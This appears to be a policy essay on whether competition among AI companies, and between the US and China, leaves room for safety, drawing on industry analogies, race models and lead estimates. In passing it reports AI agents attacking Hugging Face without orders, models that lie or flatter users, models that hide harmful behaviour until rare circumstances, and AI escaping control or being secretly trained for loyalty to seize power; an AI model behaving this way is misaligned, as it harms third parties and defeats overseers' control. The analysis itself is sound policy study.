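The United States also deregulated airline fares and routes, in 1978. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, published a study of deaths on scheduled domestic flights from 1972 to 1986. Its researchers had expected deregulation to make flying more dangerous, but the data did not support this. Flying kept getting safer, as it had since the earliest years of commercial aviation.

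Financial pressure may matter more than competition itself. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that among 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986, the less profitable ones had more accidents and incidents, especially if they were smaller. But a later study of 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that accidents were most likely when an airline's results were close to its profit goal, and less likely when results were much better or much worse, according to BYU, the researcher's university. One possible reason is that managers make small cuts to safety when they can almost reach a target.

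### Where AI fits

Competition lowered quality in the protein races and honesty in the emissions tests, but it did no visible harm at nuclear plants or at airlines after deregulation. Several differences between the cases could explain this.

| | What a competitor gains by taking less care | Who bears the harm | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Protein structures** | Credit for publishing first | Scientists who use or redo the work | Journal reviewers, and an archive that scores quality |
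| **Emissions tests** | Drivers who come back | Everyone who breathes the air | State auditors, about once a year |
| **Nuclear plants** | Lower costs, until a fault stops the plant | The owner for small faults, the public for a disaster | A regulator that can close the plant |
| **Airlines** | Lower costs, until a crash | Passengers and the airline | A federal regulator |

Good information about a product helps competition improve safety only if the people who reward the company also want it to be careful. In the emissions tests, drivers knew exactly what they were getting and preferred the careless version. Biologists could look up a structure's quality score, but the first team still got most of the credit. AI customers want some kinds of care, such as protection for their data. They have much less reason to pay for safeguards against attacks on other people, and some will prefer a model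 that refuses fewer requests.

AI risks also differ in who bears the harm. When a fault mostly hurts the company, as a shutdown hurts a reactor's owner, competition may give the company another reason to be careful. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which fits this pattern. When the harm falls on the public, AI is closer to the emissions tests. Even for nuclear plants, Hausman thinks the owners' incentives are inadequate for a catastrophe, because the law limits how much they would have to pay.

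AI companies also face weaker checks than reactor owners do. A nuclear owner who neglects maintenance risks losing all the plant's income, while California fines AI developers at most $1 million per violation. New York's experience suggests that inspections alone may not be enough if individual careless acts are hard to detect.

The protein races are the only one of these cases in which the competitors' goal was to be first. Reactor operators and airlines compete for years with equipment they already own, so a few extra weeks of maintenance won't lose them the market. AI companies compete to be first and are unsure of their rivals' progress, so the protein races are probably the best guide to how long they will test a new model. Other biologists could repair a rushed structure afterwards, and AI companies can likewise fix many faults after release, but they could not undo a catastrophe.

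The garages may resemble the firms that test AI models more than the companies that build them. If AI companies can choose and pay their own evaluators, a strict evaluator risks losing business to a lenient one, just as a strict garage did. Having more evaluators would then make the tests less reliable, unless someone other than the developer chose the evaluator.

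## Are several competing companies ever safer than one?

Competition made New York garages less honest in testing emissions because drivers preferred leniency. Competition should have the opposite effect when the people a company needs want it to be careful. AI companies need skilled researchers, who are scarce, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic believes enough of them care about safety to change how the whole industry behaves.

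### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how this race to the top works. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and some researchers take jobs there because of it. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in adopting the practice "almost without fail", because they don't want to keep losing candidates over it. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

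In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei gave an example of how competition can make AI companies more careful. One of Anthropic's early teams studied what goes on inside AI models, a field called interpretability, and the company published this research for three or four years although it had no commercial use. The work attracted recruits, and other companies then started interpretability teams, some because it inspired them and some because they didn't want to look less responsible. This removed Anthropic's advantage, so it had to find another practice that its rivals lacked. If this keeps happening, the whole industry becomes a little more careful each time.

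The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own account. He knows why people joined Anthropic, but he can only guess why its rivals changed, and they might have taken up interpretability anyway as the research became more promising. CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic, calls the company's strategy "deeply flawed" in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

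Amodei also admits that the strategy has a drawback. It works best for the leading company, which can pull the others up more strongly, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). A safety-minded company may even speed up its rivals before it releases anything. OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because it had heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot.

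Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and he thinks its record justifies the strategy. Nobody can check directly whether he is right, because there is no AI industry without Anthropic to compare with this one. The case for the strategy would be stronger if the leading company eventually had a long lead to use for safety work, but CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month.

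### Customers, insurers and courts

Customers, as well as researchers, can reward a careful company. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out that competitors may build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. Competitors also have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, and to publish safety research that makes them seem more responsible.

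Customers' influence has been mixed so far. In a LessWrong discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one reader noted that several companies had released models that "blatantly lie", and that many people, including the reader, had switched to them because they were more capable. But the reader also acknowledged that OpenAI had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much. So customers can get companies to fix some of the faults they notice. They are much less likely to notice a model that behaves well in everyday use but would act against its developer in rare circumstances.

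Courts can make a company pay for harm to people who never bought its product. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as its driver. They noted in 2019 that it was unclear who should be liable when an autonomous system hurts a member of the public.

An insurer that covers such claims has a reason to inspect AI companies and charge the careful ones less, which would give those companies an advantage over careless rivals. This works only for losses that insurers can estimate and afford. Anthropic warned its investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, so insurers probably have the least influence over the worst risks.

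Courts and insurers could put pressure on a monopoly too, but when there are several companies, they can compare one company's safeguards with another's. If four companies use a safeguard and a fifth doesn't, the fifth will find it harder to argue that the safeguard was impractical.

### More chances to succeed and to fail

Separate companies may also catch one another's mistakes, as OpenAI and Anthropic tried to do when they tested each other's models in 2025. With only one developer, fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to find what it had missed.

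In the LessWrong discussion, Davidson argued that one good company might be enough to make AI safer for everybody. It could find and share a reliable way to align powerful AI, or show by experiment that standard training methods produce AI that seeks power. It could also prove that careful development is commercially viable, which would leave its rivals without an excuse for being less careful. Another participant replied that one bad company might be enough to cause a disaster. They compared building AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of safe and dangerous systems, where every extra project is another chance to draw a dangerous one.

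Adding companies raises both the chance that one builds a dangerous AI and the chance that one finds a way to prevent it. Suppose each project has a 5 per cent chance of building an AI that escapes human control and a 40 per cent chance of finding a reliable way to prevent this. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one builds such an AI is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The chance that at least one finds the solution is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. Real companies hire one another's staff and use similar methods, so they probably share some blind spots. That would bring both figures closer to those for a single project.

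Which figure matters more depends partly on whether a safe AI can stop a dangerous one. The reader who proposed the urn doubted that it could, because killing or threatening people is easier than protecting them. On that view, having a safe system three months earlier would not help much. Hadshar was more worried about a dangerous AI with no equals than about one that has to contend with powerful, safe systems.

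It also matters whether the company that finds a solution will share it. The solution would be commercially valuable, and the same reader had seen companies share very little safety research that was directly useful in products.

Davidson expected that, for the next few years, one good company would do more good than one bad company would do harm, but he thought this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. That point may be closer now, since OpenAI decided in August 2026 that its model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

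### Two practices that spread

If the race to the top works, we should expect companies to copy safety practices that the law doesn't require, and to keep them when they become expensive. Published safety policies and outside testing are good examples to check because both have spread widely.

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023, and Amodei said it hoped others would follow, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI published its own version three months later, when no law required one. But governments were also pressing for such policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them, and California later made them compulsory for large developers. Competition may therefore explain why OpenAI moved so quickly, but governments probably did more to persuade the slower companies.

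Companies followed each other in publishing these policies more than in making them strict. The reader who proposed the urn saw pressure on companies to publish some kind of policy but no race to write good ones. Even the best policy earned only about a third of the marks in Stelling and colleagues' later grading, which fits that impression. Anthropic gave up the strictest promise, its commitment to pause, in February 2026, partly because it doubted that its rivals would be careful enough. If they had copied that commitment, Anthropic would have had less reason to drop it.

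By 2024, Amodei said, Anthropic had agreements with the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, and outside specialists tested whether its models could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI used outside testers too, but by April 2025 they sometimes had only days to examine a model. OpenAI kept using them despite commercial pressure, but the testing seems to have become less thorough.

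In September 2026, Anthropic went further and promised to admit embedded evaluators. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This may be a race to the top, but OpenAI may also have had other reasons to act. The White House Accord, which commits both companies to audits, came between the two announcements, and OpenAI was still dealing with its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The evidence for a race to the top would be stronger if a company that had signed nothing and had no recent accident did the same.

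Anthropic may also have influenced the accord, which Amodei says recommended similar steps for the whole industry. If so, competition and government reinforced each other, and it makes little sense to credit only one.

Safety policies, interpretability teams and embedded evaluators all cost money, but none has to delay a release by much. A promise to stop development could make a company lose its lead, and it was the one practice that did not last. The race to the top therefore seems to work best for safety practices that recruits can see and that do little to slow a company down.

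### Who should set the standard?

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute thinks companies should have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had. He thinks all the labs "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic is merely the most striking case because it talked so much about safety. What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause supports his view.

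Amodei can answer that in November 2026 he outlined American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of development. But the critic Dave Karpf objects to letting AI executives design the rules at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he says, but argues that Amodei's earlier proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the government to require of others. He also argues that the company will revise these proposals if they get in its way.

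Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it. Karpf imagines an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic and the same skills as the staff, but a fifth of their pay. Sooner or later that person will apply for a job there. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will have to come from people who have invested heavily in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

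The evidence so far is somewhat less bleak. OpenAI's rules for its pilot include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. METR had access to Anthropic and still published its awkward finding about the company's speed. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also end their access, which may tempt evaluators to be as lenient as New York's garages.

Tegmark and Karpf criticise self-regulation, which is different from competition. A government could set minimum standards for all companies and still let them compete for staff and customers by exceeding those standards.

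### One project instead of several

A more drastic remedy is to remove the competitors. Hadshar and Davidson examine what would happen if the United States centralised AGI development, either by merging the existing projects or by closing all but the leading one. Either option would need substantial government involvement.

The simplest argument for a merger is that American companies could no longer race each other, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model merging teams reduces the risk. A merged project could also pool the companies' computing power to get further ahead of China. It could then use that lead for safety work when it mattered most, after AI matches people and before it far surpasses them.

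A single project might also be harder to steal from, because when there are several companies, a thief needs to break into only the least secure one. One reader illustrated this with invented numbers. If thieves have a 50 per cent chance of stealing from a single project but a 33 per cent chance of stealing from each of three companies, they will succeed against at least one of the three about 70 per cent of the time.

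Each of these benefits may be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project could still race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies. A very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect and would be a more tempting target.

China might also take the merger as a sign that the United States meant to win outright. It could respond by merging its own projects, working faster, trying harder to steal American models or even blockading Taiwan. The American lead might then shrink instead of growing. Even if the lead grew, a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to use that lead to slow down.

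The merged project might also be badly run. Xavier O'Rourke, replying to *Should there be just one western AGI project?* on the EA Forum, wrote that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data, management and research, so a single project would probably be run less well than the best of several competitors. Hadshar tentatively agreed that centralising was more likely to slow progress than to speed it up.

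People disagree about whether a slower project would be bad. It would have less of a lead over China, but safety researchers would have more time. In the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, some readers pointed to nuclear fusion, where one reactor type, the tokamak, won most of the government funding for about half a century. Better designs may have gone unexplored as a result. Others replied that the materials and electronics needed did not exist earlier, so centralisation may not have been to blame.

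Hadshar and Davidson's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. There would be no competing developer with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. Without competitors, it wouldn't have to sell its best systems and could keep them to itself. The President and other officials would probably become more closely involved, since they would have only one project to deal with. A small group inside the project could secretly train AI systems to be loyal to that group, and fewer outsiders would be able to detect it. At worst, such a group could seize power permanently.

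A government could try to prevent this by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by forbidding the project to spend money on lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such limits would be strong enough. A company with competitors has to sell its products to survive, but a project without competitors would share its models only because a policy required it, and its leaders might ignore that policy once they were powerful enough.

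They guess that centralising would do more harm than good, though they are very unsure, partly because they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. One reader who took the danger more seriously cared less about the number of projects than about how good the first successful one was, and would prefer almost any human group in control to none. Another feared that a government project would be reckless, because the President might choose a leader who didn't understand the dangers.

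In a later exchange, Davidson said he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but he also thought two were probably better than six. By that standard, the United States may have too many projects, with three leading developers and several others behind them.

Hadshar and Davidson also suggest a compromise in which several companies remain but need a central body's approval before they train a much more capable AI. One reader thought so much control would amount to centralisation anyway. Davidson disagreed, because no project would have sole control of the technology.

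The companies are unlikely to merge by choice. Every chief executive but one would have to hand control to a rival, and OpenAI's founders could not even agree on who should control their own company. Antitrust law would be another obstacle. A government could force them to merge, but it would then have the concentrated power that Hadshar and Davidson fear.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

The stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter is a voluntary alternative to a merger. OpenAI promised that if a safety-minded project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. It made the promise because it worried that the last stage of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI planned to work out the details with the other project when the situation arose.

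In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the less the closest rival minds losing, the more careful the leader can be, so such a promise could be very valuable. A runner-up willing to help the leader has no enmity towards it, so the leader can take every precaution even if its lead is tiny. But the leader has to believe the promise, and Amodei doubted it while he was still at OpenAI.

The clause was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but the company no longer features it prominently. OpenAI published new principles in April that leave it out, according to Euronews (2026). In a policy document that June, OpenAI (2026) named five principles, not the charter, as the guide to its work.

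Anthropic is an obvious candidate for OpenAI's help. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and by September 2026 Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race. OpenAI has kept competing with Anthropic, but that does not prove it broke its promise, because OpenAI itself judges whether a rival qualifies for its help.

OpenAI's leaders now emphasise the danger of letting anybody win. Euronews reported that in April Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that the only solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, he and Greg Brockman wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". They asked all the labs to accept shared limits on how capable their systems become, so that cautious companies would not be left behind, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI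 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They did not propose that OpenAI help a careful leader.

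## Does the race with China leave American companies less room for safety?

The shared limits that Altman and Brockman proposed would stop one American lab from losing ground to another, but they would not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. Many people in Washington and in the industry therefore think the race with China leaves American companies no time to be more careful. But a company has to worry most about the rival that puts the most pressure on it, and for an American company that may be another American company.

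### A leader with two rivals

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the most safety a leader can maintain without losing the race is its lead over the runner-up divided by the runner-up's enmity. The example below extends that rule to two rivals at once. Its numbers are invented, and the extension is not a published result.

Suppose an American company is 0.1 ahead of an American rival with an enmity of 0.5, and 0.4 ahead of a Chinese rival with an enmity of 1, the maximum. The American rival limits the leader's safety to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the Chinese rival limits it to 0.4/1 = 0.4. If the leader goes above either limit, a rival will cut corners and overtake it, so it has to choose 0.2.

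| | Limit set by the American rival | Limit set by the Chinese rival | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 80% |
| **American rival's enmity falls to 0.2** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| **Lead over China doubles to 0.8** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| **Lead over China shrinks to 0.1** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |

At first, the American rival limits the leader's safety more than China does because it is much closer behind, even though it is less hostile. If the two American companies reconcile, the leader can double its safety before China becomes the limit. Doubling the lead over China does not let the leader be any safer while the American rival is still 0.1 behind. But if China catches up far enough, reconciliation between the American companies no longer helps.

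A leading American company's room for safety depends on how much Chinese developers would mind an American victory, but American debate is mostly about how bad a Chinese victory would be for Americans. If American officials talk about using AI to dominate China, they may make Chinese developers more hostile to an American victory and so leave American companies less room for safety.

In the example, everyone knows the gaps and even the smallest lead decides the race. If luck mattered more, neither limit would be so sharp.

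### How large are the two gaps?

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into one score. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Government testers have produced similar figures. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared models on hacking, programming, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind American models (The Decoder, *China is falling behind in the AI race*). Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested only hacking, found that two leading Chinese models matched American ones released four to seven months earlier (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models, which anyone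 can download and run.

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. It beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one test of building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 cost 40 per cent less than Anthropic's previous flagship.

Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trailed the US frontier depend on the test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the commentator scaling01 estimated a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index but only 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. More than half of the second index consists of programming and tasks for AI agents, which Kimi K3 did well. It did much worse on hard mathematics, where it was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found it well below the newest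 frontier models at hacking.

Some widely quoted figures compare scores instead of dates. Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" when the best American model was 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 per cent in October. A few percentage points can still take months to make up, so these figures don't contradict those based on dates.

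All the estimates in months measure how long ago American models reached the level that Chinese ones have now. scaling01 also made a forecast, expecting Moonshot and Z.ai to need nearly nine months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. That would take them to the end of the year, by which time American companies would have advanced further. By late November, Chinese models were at risk of falling up to nine months behind, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Ahmed blames, among other things, export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one.

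Release dates also understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, or an early version of it, six weeks before the launch. scaling01 guesses that American labs' more thorough safety testing may hide another month of the lead. If so, safety testing already shortens American companies' visible lead over China by about a month.

The gap between the American companies is harder to measure in months, but it looks much smaller. According to scaling01, OpenAI and Anthropic have followed almost the same path on the Artificial Analysis index, while Google has fallen behind the best Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic released their flagship models 30 days apart in the summer of 2026. CA23, the critic of Anthropic's strategy, expected the company's lead to be less than a month.

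On Epoch AI's index, by contrast, Anthropic may be pulling away. Its score has been rising by 25 points a year, compared with about 14 for OpenAI. Without Mythos Preview, however, Anthropic's rate drops to 18, and one model is weak evidence of a trend.

The earlier rule can be applied to these figures if each month of lead is worth the same amount of capability. If a domestic rival is one month behind and a Chinese rival with an enmity of 1 is five months behind, the Chinese rival sets the tighter limit only when the domestic rival's enmity is below 0.2. If the Chinese rival is eight months behind, that threshold falls to about 0.13. Enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic seems unlikely to be that low, given how their leaders talk about each other and how much money is at stake. But the Artificial Analysis index suggests that the Chinese rival is only 1.5 months behind, which raises the threshold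 to 0.67. So the race between American companies probably leaves less room for safety than the race with China if general ability decides the outcome, but the two races limit safety about equally if programming ability does.

### The argument for keeping up speed

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" To win, his administration wants to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build AGI first. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

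Investors make the same case in terms of values. Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants America to win so that its way of life is "not displaced by the much darker Chinese vision".

The American Enterprise Institute cited the race with China in arguing against a proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Shortly after the proposal came out in October 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced more than $53 billion of investment and a plan to build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues note that the institute took the announcement as proof that China would not wait.

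Anthropic also holds a version of this view, although it argues for more caution than most of its competitors. In a May 2026 policy paper, it wrote, "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead." In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that staying out of AI could leave it to authoritarian governments, and that rushing to build it would be reckless. Anthropic wants the government to extend America's lead by denying China chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor in China's progress that the United States could control.

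This argument is strongest when a lead of a few months might be decisive. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months rather than years away, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). China had got closer than they expected. If a careful American company stops for three months then and a Chinese one doesn't, the world gets the dangerous system anyway, perhaps from a developer that tested it less.

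Someone who accepts all this could also defend the race between American companies by arguing that it makes each of them work faster and so keeps the country ahead. Gul makes a related point about China, where dozens of companies build capable models, so the country stays in the race even if one or two of them fail. Having three leading companies instead of one gives the United States some of the same protection.

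But in the example above, a lead that comes from domestic rivalry does little for safety, because the same rivalry stops the leader from using it. If the American companies ended their race and lost some speed as a result, the leader would still have room for more safety than before unless the lead over China fell by more than half, from 0.4 to below 0.2. People who want to preserve the rivalry to protect the lead would have to show that the rivalry accounts for at least half of it, or that the lead is valuable for reasons other than safety.

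They would also have to explain what leading means. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei doesn't fully support his claims about the danger of a Chinese lead. A country could have the best model and still be weaker in manufacturing, energy or engineering talent, and Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay: if AI becomes powerful enough to make those other strengths irrelevant, the United States may not be able to control it either. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* is harsher, comparing the company's confidence about China to religious faith.

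### How much time does safety take?

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the cost of the rules that American legislators were considering in 2025. The rules would require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, test their models for abilities such as building biological weapons, and report dangerous results. They would also bar the companies from punishing whistleblowers.

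Alexander based his estimate for the tests on two non-profits that do similar work, METR and Apollo Research, whose budgets he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed a large company would spend $25 million on them, which would add about 0.1 per cent to the cost of training a future flagship model, at least $25 billion. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would matter more than the direct expense, and suggested 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for the audits and chip-tracking that campaigners might ask for next.

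Alexander estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. The safety rules would use 2 per cent of America's computing power, leaving it with about 9.8 times as much as China. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, the rules would shorten it by three to six days. His estimate of the lead now looks too long, because most measures put it well under a year. With a shorter lead, the loss would be even smaller.

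*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, objected that companies can't keep safety work separate from everything else. If researchers have to wait for evaluators and coordinate with them, the whole organisation slows down. Alexander replied in the blog's comments that his 1 per cent already included this. Neither had measured the slowdown, so the figure rests on what a few lab employees told Alexander.

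Some precautions take far more computing power or time than the ones in Alexander's estimate. When OpenAI widened its monitoring in August 2026, the monitored work needed about 20 per cent more computing power. If everything a company did needed that much more, it would lose one to two months by the same arithmetic. OpenAI also held back its largest training run for up to three weeks. A three-week delay would use up about a tenth of a seven-month lead over a Chinese rival, but most of a one-month lead over an American one.

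So an American company that spends extra time on safety would lose its lead to another American company much sooner than to a Chinese one. On most estimates, a month of extra testing would still leave the United States ahead of China, but the company that did the testing might fall behind an American rival.

A few safety measures could lengthen the American lead. Rules that make companies protect their models from theft also keep out Chinese spies. Chips that report their location would help governments verify a future pause and, in the meantime, make smuggling harder. Alexander adds that a small rule now may prevent a much heavier one later, because governments tend to overreact after a catastrophe.

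### Who brings up China, and when?

Alexander thinks the industry invokes competition with China to avoid regulation but disregards it when there is something to sell. Nvidia has lobbied for permission to sell advanced chips to Chinese customers. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, opposed safety regulation and also worked to loosen chip export controls.

People who oppose the safety rules because they fear China should worry far more about chip exports. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If the government allowed large exports, the ratio would fall to about two. By the conversion used above, a lasting fall from ten to two would shorten America's lead by 8 to 17 months,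 compared with a few days for the safety rules.

Rendall and colleagues also cite *When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, which discusses technology companies as "power brokers" in the US–China race. Companies have more influence than most over how the race is portrayed, because they know how far along they are and politicians have to rely on them.

Not every company fits this description. In the week of the May US–China summit, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported an Illinois bill that would require safety reports from AI labs, Axios reported. Anthropic says it has stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, so it must have lost some customers. Its support for export controls is weaker evidence, since Anthropic doesn't sell chips and the controls hold back its competitors.

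An argument that serves the speaker's interests can still be correct. People with nothing to sell, including Bauschard, agree that the United States shouldn't stop unilaterally. But self-interested speakers often move from the claim that a long American halt would help China, which is probably true, to the much less plausible claim that a safety report would help China too.

Spending also suggests which rivals the companies care about. Google and Microsoft sell to many of the same customers, so when chips are scarce, each loses more if the other gets them than if Alibaba does. Alexander notes that Zuckerberg offered as much as $1 billion for a single AI researcher while trying to catch up with OpenAI. That would have paid for 20 years of the federal agency's work to stop chip smuggling, which had a budget of about $50 million a year.

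### Does the national race loosen or tighten government control?

The race with China gives the government a reason to leave AI companies alone so that they can move faster. The Trump administration has often talked as if only speed mattered, and along with the leading companies it has pushed for one national AI standard in place of differing state laws. But a government that sees AI as a strategic weapon also wants to decide who can use it.

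Both impulses were visible in June 2026, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which officials would see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and stated that this did not create a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article concludes that the United States now has a de facto licensing system.

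The national race therefore tightened control in this case, through a law meant to keep technology from foreign rivals. The control limited who could use a finished model. It did not require anyone to develop the next one more slowly, and it does little about a model that escapes its developer's control.

Government control could ease the race between companies, because no company falls behind by obeying a rule that binds all of them. An order to only one company intensifies the race. While Anthropic's strongest models were off the market for 19 days, customers could switch to a competitor's. Companies also need to know that officials treat their rivals the same way, but in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

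Controls on model releases also affect the race with China. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 seemed to catch up partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back better models while the law was unclear. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes a security researcher who studies attacks by experimenting with the best models. He feared that if Americans couldn't use those models while Chinese ones kept improving, defenders would be less able to anticipate attacks. Others quoted in the article thought China still lacked the chips and data to threaten the American lead.

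The administration was talking to Beijing while it tightened control at home. In May, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed a global system for governing AI that could include China. By mid-September, both governments were voicing concern about AI's dangers, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). After a summit that month, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

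Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but didn't say what these were. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

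Neither government has disclosed any limit on what companies may build or how quickly. The incident channel may still be useful. Rendall and colleagues worry that AI could cause a war by accident, because AI systems can't be counted the way missiles can, and two countries may each think they are stronger. A secret cyberattack might also leave one side weaker than it realises. If an American or Chinese AI agent attacked the other country without orders, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a quick and believable explanation could prevent a dangerous response. Such an explanation would reduce uncertainty between the governments, but an American company still wouldn't know how much time it had for testing.

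### Must rival states race?

Two models published in May 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether fear of a disaster can slow two states down.

In Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, it can't. A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Suppose deploying AGI first and safely is worth 100 and coming second is worth 0. Whoever deploys first has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs both states an amount *D*. Then

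deploying first is worth 60 − 0.4*D*

letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.4*D*

Going first is worth 60 more than waiting, whatever *D* is. If *D* is 1,000, the state that goes first can expect −340 and the one that waits can expect −400, so it is better to go first even though both would much prefer that neither did. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". The region gets larger as the disaster gets worse, because more deployments have a negative expected value and the states still deploy. The five companies in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' race face the same trap.

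Roussel and colleagues let both states pause. In the simplified example, if the rival will wait as long as you do, waiting is worth 0 and deploying is worth −340. The choice now depends on the size of the disaster. If it is under 150, deploying is still worth more than 0, and the states race. If it is above 150, each state prefers to wait if it trusts the other to do the same.

The argument depends mainly on what a state expects its rival to do if it holds back. Tan assumes that the race has already begun and the rival will keep accelerating. He accepts that restraint can be stable in models where the two sides choose before the race starts. He also assumes that the danger is the same whichever side deploys. If one side's system were safer, or if waiting made a disaster less likely, the two disaster terms would no longer cancel out.

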